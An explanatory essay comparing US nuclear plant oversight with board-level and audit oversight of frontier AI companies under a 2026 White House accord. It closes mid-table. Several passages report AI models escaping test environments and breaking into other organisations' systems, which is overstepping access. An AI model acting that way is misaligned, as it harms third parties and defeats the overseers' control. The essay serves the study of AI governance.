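# US nuclear utility oversight as a model for the boards of frontier AI companies

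## How nuclear plants and frontier AI companies are overseen

Electricity companies in the United States run their nuclear reactors under several layers of oversight. Some overseers work for the company, others come from the rest of the industry, and a federal agency oversees them all. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them), have had much less oversight. In September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House that they would build a broadly similar system of internal controls, staff to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to receive the findings. Their boards must now work out how much of the nuclear system they can copy, and how useful the copy would be without the parts that only an industry or a government can supply.

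### The layers at a nuclear utility

The United States has more than ninety commercial power reactors. The company that holds the federal licence to run a reactor, called the licensee, is legally responsible for its safety, no matter how many others check its work.

Plant management is closest to the reactor. It consists of the shift crew in the control room, whose operators hold individual federal licences, and the maintenance, engineering and site managers. They run the plant, follow the procedures and record what goes wrong.

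The independent review group comes next. Its members are technical experts, either employees or outside consultants, who review safety decisions but do not run the plant. They read proposed changes to equipment and procedures, re-examine past faults, and tell senior executives what they think the plant staff missed. They need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the plant's engineers, and it helps if nobody judges them on how many days the reactor ran that year.

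Many utility boards also have a nuclear oversight committee, which oversees nuclear safety. Its members hear from the executive in charge of the reactors and from people who can contradict that executive. Executives operate the plants and decide whether one stays shut for a repair. Directors influence those decisions through budgets, pay and the choice of executives.

Two organizations outside the utility also oversee its plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up in 1979, sends experienced people to evaluate each member's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down.

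These layers operate in parallel, so several people with different employers and different reasons to care examine the same problem. Suppose a backup cooling pump fails a routine test. The shift crew declares it out of service, and from that moment the company has a fixed time under its licence to repair the pump or shut the reactor down. Engineers look for the cause. Some weeks later, the review group may ask whether the same defect could disable the second pump, and if similar faults accumulate, the board committee should hear of the trend. Meanwhile, an NRC inspector stationed at the plant can read the crew's fault report the morning after the test.

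Much of the nuclear oversight system took its present form after failures. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of one reactor's core melted. In 1996 the NRC barred the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut from restarting without a vote of its commissioners. An engineer's complaints about refuelling had revealed that the plants departed from their licence documents and that managers had retaliated against staff who raised concerns. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold the pressure.

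The utilities founded INPO in the year of the Three Mile Island accident. At Millstone, the NRC added an outside monitor, a third party placed in a company to check its conduct and report to a regulator or the public. Most plants never have one. Davis-Besse complicates the case for copying this system, because corrosion continued there for years even though the plant had its own safety reviewers, INPO evaluated it and the NRC inspected it.

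### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The AI companies' nearest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord concerns the models that companies train and sell now as well as future systems that might outthink people.

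*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Later announcements name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because its main business is selling the chips the others use to train their models.

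Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models got out of the environment meant to contain them. Rugaber and colleagues note that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

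The document centers on "four layers of controls and audits". Much of the wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, that is, whether they behave as their developers intend. The monitoring runs through both training and deployment and takes in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
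- **An internal checking team.** Each company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same thing, whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **An independent board committee.** A committee of directors oversees the people who run the controls, receives their reports along with those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

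Two features of this wording matter for the comparison with reactors. The checking team and the outside auditor both ask whether controls operate "as intended", and the intention is the company's own. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works exactly as its designers meant it to. An NRC inspector has the terms of a federal licence to compare the plant against, which the licensee cannot rewrite on its own. The other feature is the absence of any explicit hold power, meaning authority to stop a test, training run or release until a stated condition is met. A determined board committee might read such a power into its duty to see problems fixed, but a cautious one could as easily decide that its job is to receive reports. (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that predates the Accord, can halt a release.)

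The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's answer to the incidents. Those present disagreed about how much they had done. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

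Outside opinion was similarly divided. Rugaber and colleagues quote two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation also includes better safety methods. Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves when both the models and the consequences of their break-ins were growing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society went further, arguing that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies already did some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The Accord therefore adds less of a new constraint, though the overlap also suggests that the companies consider the steps feasible.

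### The timetable

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force, and agreed on deadlines for five steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

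Of the companies' five promises, the one about directors is the weakest. According to the White House statement, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. A company is to hire its auditor at least a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. Its board committee is to meet by the day the standards are due, but, as Stan stresses, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At many companies, the first board review could well happen before an outside audit is complete. That may be acceptable for a first meeting, where directors could decide what they want the auditor to examine, but it would be a poor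 basis for telling the public that a company complies.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the "critical areas" the controls are to cover have not yet been defined, that there is no deadline for putting the full safeguards into practice, and that companies face no clear penalty for missing a date. Faisal also reports that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of each using a separate channel.

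### Matching the layers

Set beside the nuclear system, the Accord covers the inside of the company fairly well and the outside hardly at all.

| Nuclear utility | Accord | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plant management | Internal controls | Plant managers work to a federal licence; AI companies set their own standards |
| Independent review group | Internal checking team | Nuclear reviewers question safety decisions; the AI team checks that controls work |
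| Outside experts whom the utility hires for reviews | External auditor or evaluator | The Accord makes the outsider a layer of its own |
| Nuclear oversight committee | Independent board committee | Similar on paper; the AI committees have little or no record yet |
| INPO | **Missing** | Signatories will discuss standards but not evaluate one another |
| NRC | **Missing** | No licence to lose |
| Outside monitor after a serious failure | **Missing** | Nobody has authority under the Accord to impose one |

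The external auditor is the hardest item to match to a nuclear counterpart. Like INPO, it looks at a company from outside, but its relationship to the company is closer to that of the consultants a utility hires to strengthen its own reviews, who can be excellent but still work for the client. An AI company chooses its auditor under the Accord, and the quoted wording has no rule about who may pay, select or dismiss that auditor. A utility does not choose its INPO evaluators from competing firms and cannot replace them with more agreeable ones.

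There are some early steps toward the missing layers. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is roughly what an industry body does before it begins inspections. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the task force, may permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If they establish one and it sends people into member companies, it would begin to fill the gap opposite INPO in the table.

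Frontier AI companies have even less of an equivalent to the NRC. An executive order earlier in the year set up a voluntary 30-day window for federal agencies to examine the models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. The government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The task force has so far relied on firm language. In October, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). NRC inspectors don't need to give such warnings because licensees already know the agency's powers.

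Directors of a nuclear utility can therefore compare what their executives tell them with what INPO and the NRC have found, and if they ignore a warning, someone with power over the plant may act on it. Directors of an AI company under the Accord have to rely on their own staff, an auditor the company hired, and whatever they think to ask. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the companies' boards will "independently review the reports that come from the auditors", so the boards' oversight depends a good deal on those reports.

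### Earlier comparisons between AI and nuclear technology

Researchers were applying nuclear history to AI well before the Accord, but mostly for other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so explicitly and sorts them by the problem each addresses.

One body of work studies how societies first tried to control nuclear technology in the 1930s and 1940s. It covers the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. A second body of work concerns rivalry between states. Hatz describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI, suggesting that countries could discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure it requires. A third, large body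 of work looks for models among international institutions and treaties, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a similar body for AI.

All of this broadly belongs to the comparison with nuclear weapons. The worry is that a state or other group will use the technology against others, or race to acquire it first, and the remedies are treaties, secrecy, deterrence and control of materials. Hatz collects critics' strong objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military hardware; software is hard to detect and count; private firms lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes; and no event has produced the kind of agreement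 about AI's dangers that the bombing of Hiroshima produced about nuclear weapons.

The remaining works in the review deal with how a country can regulate a useful but hazardous civilian technology to keep it from causing harm. They use nuclear reactors as an example, usually alongside aviation, medicines or finance. Hatz describes this strand as relatively new and quite optimistic. Several of its contributors want a single external body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Wasil and colleagues (2024) recommend "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. Trout (2024) examines nuclear liability law, including its insurance requirements, as a precedent for AI catastrophes, and Ortega (2025) advises developers to decide beforehand which incidents they will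 have to report. Others would let private firms audit governance and security under public supervision, but have public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical models. The Accord leaves all of these tasks to the companies and the auditors they choose.

Some of the standard objections to the nuclear analogy are weaker when the comparison is with reactors. Private companies run most American reactors for profit, much as private companies train AI models. Overseers mainly try to prevent accidents, which the company also wants to avoid. Detection is less of an obstacle too, because overseers work inside the plant with the company's cooperation and don't have to find hidden facilities in satellite photographs. Other objections still apply. Hatz reports concerns within this strand about the opacity of AI models, technology companies' control over them, the sensitivity of the information an overseer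 would need, and safety goals that may be ambiguous. AI also changes much faster than reactors do.

Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that much of its use does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and even a mismatch between the two fields can be instructive. This is persuasive for Hatz's purposes, but copying an institution is more demanding, as Hatz also says of direct policy transfer. If an AI company sets up a board committee because such committees work at nuclear utilities, it also needs the conditions that make them work there, or substitutes for those conditions. Hatz's summary of the reactor-safety strand offers limited help with this. It covers lessons about regulators, liability, incident reporting, and risk management and safety culture in general,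 but does not discuss utility directors or INPO.

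## The board's safety committee

A board usually gives each committee a charter, a short document that sets out who may sit on the committee, what it should examine and what it may decide. Several nuclear utilities publish theirs. Charters are limited evidence of how well a committee works, since an inattentive committee can comply with a good one, but they show what experienced boards chose to write down. An AI company drafting rules for the committee it promised under the Accord could borrow whole paragraphs from them.

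### Who sits on a nuclear oversight committee

Constellation Energy and Duke Energy set few requirements for who can sit on their nuclear oversight committees. Constellation runs the largest fleet of reactors in the United States. Its *Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2025) has the board appoint three or more directors, none of whom needs any nuclear experience. Duke's *Operations and Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2023) requires at least two members and also sets no requirement about their background. Neither charter excludes executives who sit on the board, and at both companies a majority of the board can remove a committee member at any time, with or without cause.

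PG&E, the California utility that runs the Diablo Canyon plant, has stricter rules. According to its *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026), every member of its Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee is an independent director, and each must have substantial expertise in at least one field on a list that PG&E agreed on with the state's utility regulator. The list covers wildfire safety, the safe operation of gas networks, and a third category that combines corporate risk management with nuclear safety. PG&E's history of deadly wildfires and a fatal gas explosion helps explain the list. A member can qualify for the third category through risk management alone, so even this committee could meet its rule without anyone who has worked in the nuclear industry.

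Some boards recruit well beyond what their rules require. The chair of Entergy's nuclear committee is a retired admiral who directed the US Navy's reactor programme from 2004 to 2012, according to the company's profile *Kirk Donald* (2026). Duke's committee includes Caroline Dorsa, whom Duke Energy lists as the retired chief financial officer of another utility, Public Service Enterprise Group. Many disputes about nuclear safety are partly about money, such as whether to replace a worn component this year or inspect it again next year, so it helps to have a director who can tell whether the budget covers what the company has promised.

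The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the federal government, was late to create a separate nuclear safety committee. TVA's *Minutes of Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2010) record that nuclear safety had until then been one duty of the People and Performance Committee, which also dealt with executive pay. The new committee, which at first had only two members, took over that duty and the board's separate written practice on the use of independent nuclear advisers. At the same meeting, the chairman offered congratulations on a Browns Ferry reactor's 586 days of continuous operation. Reactors that run without interruption are often well maintained, but the new committee's job included asking which repairs had been put off until the next shutdown.

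TVA has since turned the committee into the Operations and Nuclear Oversight Committee, whose four members also oversee the rest of the power system, according to TVA's *Committees of the Board*. Duke's committee also covers gas, other power plants and environmental matters, while PG&E's also covers wildfires and cybersecurity. Of the four companies' committees, only Constellation's deals with nuclear power alone. Combining committees saves directors' time, but a bad wildfire season could easily distract them from a slow decline at a reactor. AI companies will be similarly tempted to give model safety to an audit committee that already oversees financial statements, privacy and legal compliance.

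### What the members see and hear

The Duke and Constellation committees meet at least four times a year, and PG&E's met seven times in 2025. Constellation's committee should hold at least two of its meetings at a nuclear site, and Duke's rotates its meetings between the company's nuclear stations and headquarters.

Constellation Energy expects members to use these visits to talk directly to station staff, observe the plant's condition and learn about changes in "low-probability, high consequence" risks. A director in a control room might notice something that a slide presentation would leave out, such as operators glancing at the site manager before answering a question.

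Between meetings, Constellation's committee receives a monthly report from senior managers on key indicators at every plant, and prompt notice of any significant incident. These indicators could include the number of unplanned shutdowns or how often a backup system was unavailable. The committee compares its plants with the rest of the industry, which is possible because other utilities measure much the same things. A director without an engineering degree can then ask why one plant has, say, twice as many unplanned shutdowns as similar plants elsewhere.

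More important, members hear from people who do not run the reactors. Constellation's committee gets all the minutes and reports of the company's independent Nuclear Safety Review Boards and periodically meets their members. It also meets the Nuclear Oversight Department, an internal group that reports to the committee separately from plant managers. It reads the results of major NRC inspections and INPO evaluations, along with non-financial audit findings, and follows up on what managers said they would do about them. Duke Energy's committee goes further and periodically meets the NRC and INPO themselves, so directors can question inspectors directly instead of relying on an executive's summary of their views.

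Neither charter guarantees a private session with the chief nuclear officer (the executive in charge of the reactors) or with the reviewers. Duke's committee can arrange one because it may exclude anyone from a meeting, and Constellation's chair, who sets the agenda, presumably can too. An AI company would do better to make private sessions a standing agenda item. If a committee asks the head of research to leave only when something seems wrong, the request will look like an accusation, and polite directors may avoid making it.

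Both committees may hire and dismiss advisers and set the advisers' fees without asking management. Constellation must provide whatever funding its committee decides it needs for advisers. Duke's committee may also investigate any matter it considers of interest. These powers are easy for a company to grant, and they matter most when directors no longer believe what executives tell them.

### Whether the committee can stop a reactor

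A nuclear oversight committee's role is advisory. Duke Energy describes its committee's role as "review, observation and comment", which "in no way alters management's authority, responsibility or accountability". Constellation's committee "advises and assists" the full board, and can act in the board's place only on matters the board has delegated to it. Its charter gives it no standing authority to shut a plant down or keep one from restarting.

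The committee gives advice, and the full board has the power to act on it. If reviewers report that the same type of valve keeps failing at one plant, the committee can ask for a repair date and, if it finds the answer unsatisfactory, tell the other directors. The board can then use its control of budgets, pay and appointments, and in principle it could order management to close the plant until the work is done. TVA's *Commitment To Nuclear Safety*, a policy statement archived in 2013, gives the full board the decision on the most serious questions, including proposals "to cease nuclear plant operations".

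Pay is the more routine way to influence managers. At PG&E the safety committee works with the pay committee to choose the safety measures that count towards executives' bonuses, and helps judge whether executives have met them. The safety committee's chair also chairs the utility's board, which presumably makes it harder for managers to treat the committee as unimportant. In a briefing for state regulators, PG&E (2025) said the committee's six independent members review investigations into the causes of failures and give feedback "for action" to managers, who remain responsible for acting on it.

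The directors don't need to be able to stop a reactor quickly, because the shift crew can do so within seconds and the licence or the NRC can force the company to. The directors can concentrate on slower problems, such as a maintenance budget that has been too small for years. An AI company that copied only the committee would be copying a body designed for a setting where other people already had the power to stop operations.

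### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more formal power than any of these. The company formed it in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Four months later, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes, it became an independent committee of the board and Altman left. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee, with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would also approve the company's safety framework and receive reports on models after their release.

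The first members of the independent committee were Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and became the committee's chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Kolter was the only specialist in AI technology. Duke's and Constellation's charters do not require their nuclear committees to include a specialist in nuclear technology.

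At first the committee's power rested on a policy that OpenAI's board could change by itself. Changing it became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to do so. The business is now run by OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

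The two agreements contain several terms that strengthen the SSC. The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, went through them one by one:

- The SSC oversees safety and security across the development and deployment of models, and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in that area.
- It can require measures to reduce risks, up to halting a release.
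- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe all meetings of the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must supply the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

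Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had. That is probably an accurate description of the committee's powers, but OpenAI can no longer quietly take them back, because it has now promised state officials that the committee will have them.

#### The committee's record

The committee has used its hold power, though the public learned this only because of a lawsuit. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026, he testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also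 delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, because it comes from sworn testimony about specific acts. But nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what had to change before they could go ahead. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. A case where the committee said no just after a rival had released a better model would be more revealing.

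OpenAI has since shown that it sometimes puts off a release for safety reasons, which is encouraging, but these decisions are not evidence that the SSC made it do so. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and slowed the model's development as its own safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the eve of the Accord it held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Management can delay a model whenever it likes, much as a plant manager can shut a reactor without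 consulting a director.

The SSC's power to halt work is clearest for releases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping a release would not have prevented that. Whether the SSC could have stopped the testing depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security" in the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval. Not For Private Gain notes that neither the interpretation nor the contract is public. A committee modelled on the SSC should have explicit authority over dangerous tests and training runs, as well as over the use of new models inside the company.

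A committee with the power to hold a model back also needs a standard for deciding when to do so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, dates from April 2025, although the company had said it would review the document at least once a year. The framework left the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update, so OpenAI had to work them out as Astra approached that level. In August it promised to revise the framework. Since the SSC's duties include approving OpenAI's safety framework, an attentive committee would have wanted that gap closed beforehand. The SSC may have asked for this, but its minutes are confidential.

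#### Independence and staff

When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, every member of the OpenAI Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two directors OpenAI had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both lead companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. On safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, so in theory the overlap should do no harm. In practice, it is difficult for directors to discuss revenue forecasts and then disregard them when they consider a release later that day.

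The agreements with the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Later in September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He would have only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet the requirement, and it gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

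Christiano will remain an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models, but will stay out of all model evaluations and OpenAI matters. It would be a scandal if an NRC adviser sat on a utility's board. Christiano's arrangement is easier to defend because the center cannot license or block models, but the government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators for as long as the arrangement lasts.

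The shortage of staff is the more serious weakness. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". The report's finding calls for some caution because one signatory, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, is a longstanding critic of OpenAI. The agreement under which the company supplies staff is also not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. But Calvin had singled out the same point a year earlier, when he told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff. OpenAI could have addressed the concern by publishing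 the number of staff who work for the committee.

The nuclear charters do not give directors a permanent staff either, but utility committees already receive reports from people whose job is to find fault with the plants. OpenAI's committee hears from company leaders and the company's own safety teams. If it wants someone else to review the same evidence, it probably has to arrange that itself, so it needs staff more than a utility committee does.

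### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, made the way its directors are chosen its main safeguard. As the company described it in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and the number it elects was to rise in stages to a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could, however, change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Christiano was one of the first trustees before he went into government, which suggests that AI companies regard few people as both expert and independent.

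The trust acts more slowly than OpenAI's committee. Trustees who feared that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model could not stop the release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them to change the decision, and the model might be in use by then. But the power to choose directors affects everything a board does, including its choice of chief executive. Most utilities have no such body, because shareholders elect their directors. TVA is a partial exception. The US president appoints its directors and the Senate confirms them, so people with no financial stake in TVA decide who oversees it. Anthropic's stock-market listing in 2026 makes the trust more important, because the directors must now also satisfy public investors.

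A trust's power to appoint directors does not determine who on the board reads the safety reports. Anthropic could give its safety committee a majority of trust-elected directors and a hold power like the SSC's. Neither OpenAI nor any of the utilities has that combination.

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have traditionally assigned oversight of major risks to their audit committees. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Under stock-exchange rules, a director with no significant ties to the company can count as independent even if the founder could vote that director out at the next annual meeting. The utilities in this comparison have no controlling founder. A committee of independent directors would therefore offer less protection at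 these three AI companies than at Duke or PG&E, unless the founder also agreed not to remove members for exercising a hold.

### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the companies' commitments. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to score the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted many of the criteria from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

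Stelling and colleagues include board-level oversight as one of six parts of their governance category, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75%, and this gap of 55 percentage points was the widest in any category. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

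The large gap is rather hopeful for boards, because it means companies could improve a great deal by copying what a competitor has already promised, without waiting for advances in the science of AI safety. The detailed results on the people who would inform a committee are bleaker. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, which earned it 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on the involvement of internal auditors. A board committee at one of those companies could have excellent members and still hear about safety mostly from the people who want to release the model.

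Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are limited to what companies wrote down, and that they measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. OpenAI's framework, for example, predates the agreements with the attorneys general and does not mention the power those agreements gave the SSC to require safeguards or stop a deployment, so anyone judging the committee from that document would underrate it. Another company could be overrated because its framework describes board oversight well, even though its directors seldom ask questions.

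### Can part-time directors judge frontier research?

The SSC appears to have more authority than the two utility committees whose charters set out their powers most fully, but weaker sources of information.

| | Constellation | Duke | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | No nuclear experience required | No nuclear experience required | Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers |
| Independence | Charter does not exclude executives | Charter does not exclude executives | No executives since September 2024; large overlap with the company's board |
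| Staff and advisers | Hires its own, and the company must pay | Hires its own and sets their fees | No publicly visible staff |
| Access | Monthly indicators, site visits, internal reviewers, NRC and INPO results | Site visits, meetings with internal reviewers, NRC and INPO | Briefings by company leaders and safety teams; chair observes company board meetings |
| Hold power | None | None | Can halt a release; authority over tests and training unclear |

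A sceptic could object that none of this matters much because the members are part-timers: Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company. Even the researchers who trained a model may disagree about what it can do, so a director who reads a summary the week before a release is unlikely to settle the question. The sceptic would expect the committee either to approve whatever management recommends or to delay models more or less at random.

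Utility directors cannot check a reactor physics calculation either, so they rely on people who can. TVA's board had a written practice for using independent nuclear advisers before it had a nuclear committee. A director has to find out whether competent people disagree, whether managers have dealt with the disagreement, and whether the repairs promised last year were made, and most of this takes persistence more than knowledge of physics.

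The answer is convincing about the directors' own knowledge, and OpenAI's committee now has more technical expertise than many utility committees have. Kolter's testimony also shows that a committee can use a hold power by asking for more data and waiting, even if it can't settle a scientific dispute. If management has to show that a model is ready, directors only have to recognise an inadequate explanation, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous.

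The nuclear precedent is less convincing about the experts that directors would hire. A nuclear adviser can compare a plant with its licence, with decades of operating records and with dozens of similar plants. An adviser on AI has few such reference points. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning. Two competent advisers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without either making a mistake. The directors would then have to choose between them, which the sceptic says they cannot do. The best protection is to set measurable conditions for a release before anyone knows the results, so that the argument takes place when less money depends on it.

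Time is the other difficulty. A committee that meets four times a year suits a reactor that changes slowly and has federal inspectors on site between meetings. OpenAI's members have to follow several models a year, with nobody doing the inspectors' job. More meetings would help a little, but the committee mainly needs a few full-time people who can read test results as they arrive, talk to the researchers and tell the directors which questions to ask. The committee should decide their pay and promotion, because staff on loan from the company would know that they have to go back. Under Constellation's rule, the committee chooses its own advisers and the company pays what the committee decides. OpenAI and the Foundation could put that rule into their agreement almost unchanged.

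## Independent technical review inside the company

Several groups of engineers have usually debated a safety problem before it reaches a utility's directors. A committee of plant staff reviews proposed changes. An off-site board, made up mostly of people who do not work at the plant, meets a few times a year to look for problems the committee missed. Quality assurance staff audit whether people follow the rules. Some plants have also had an Independent Safety Engineering Group, a small team of full-time engineers who take no part in running the reactor. The Accord's signatories could model their internal checking teams on any of these groups.

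### The review groups at a nuclear plant

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group (CENG) ran plants including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Nine Mile Point in New York, which are now part of Constellation's fleet. Its *Quality Assurance Topical Report* contains detailed rules for the plant committee and the off-site board. The engineering group was a response to Three Mile Island. Eisenhut, the NRC's licensing director, included it as item I.B.1.2 in *NUREG-0737*, a 1980 letter listing the improvements the agency wanted after the accident. The NRC's *Operational Review* (1981) describes the group the agency's staff expected at a new plant.

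| | Plant review committee | Off-site review board | Independent Safety Engineering Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least five, chosen by the plant's general manager | At least five, with only a minority from the plant's operating staff | At least five full-time engineers who work at the plant |
| Quorum | The chair or a vice chair, plus two others | A majority, including the chair or vice chair; only a minority may have charge of running reactors | None, because it is a permanent team |
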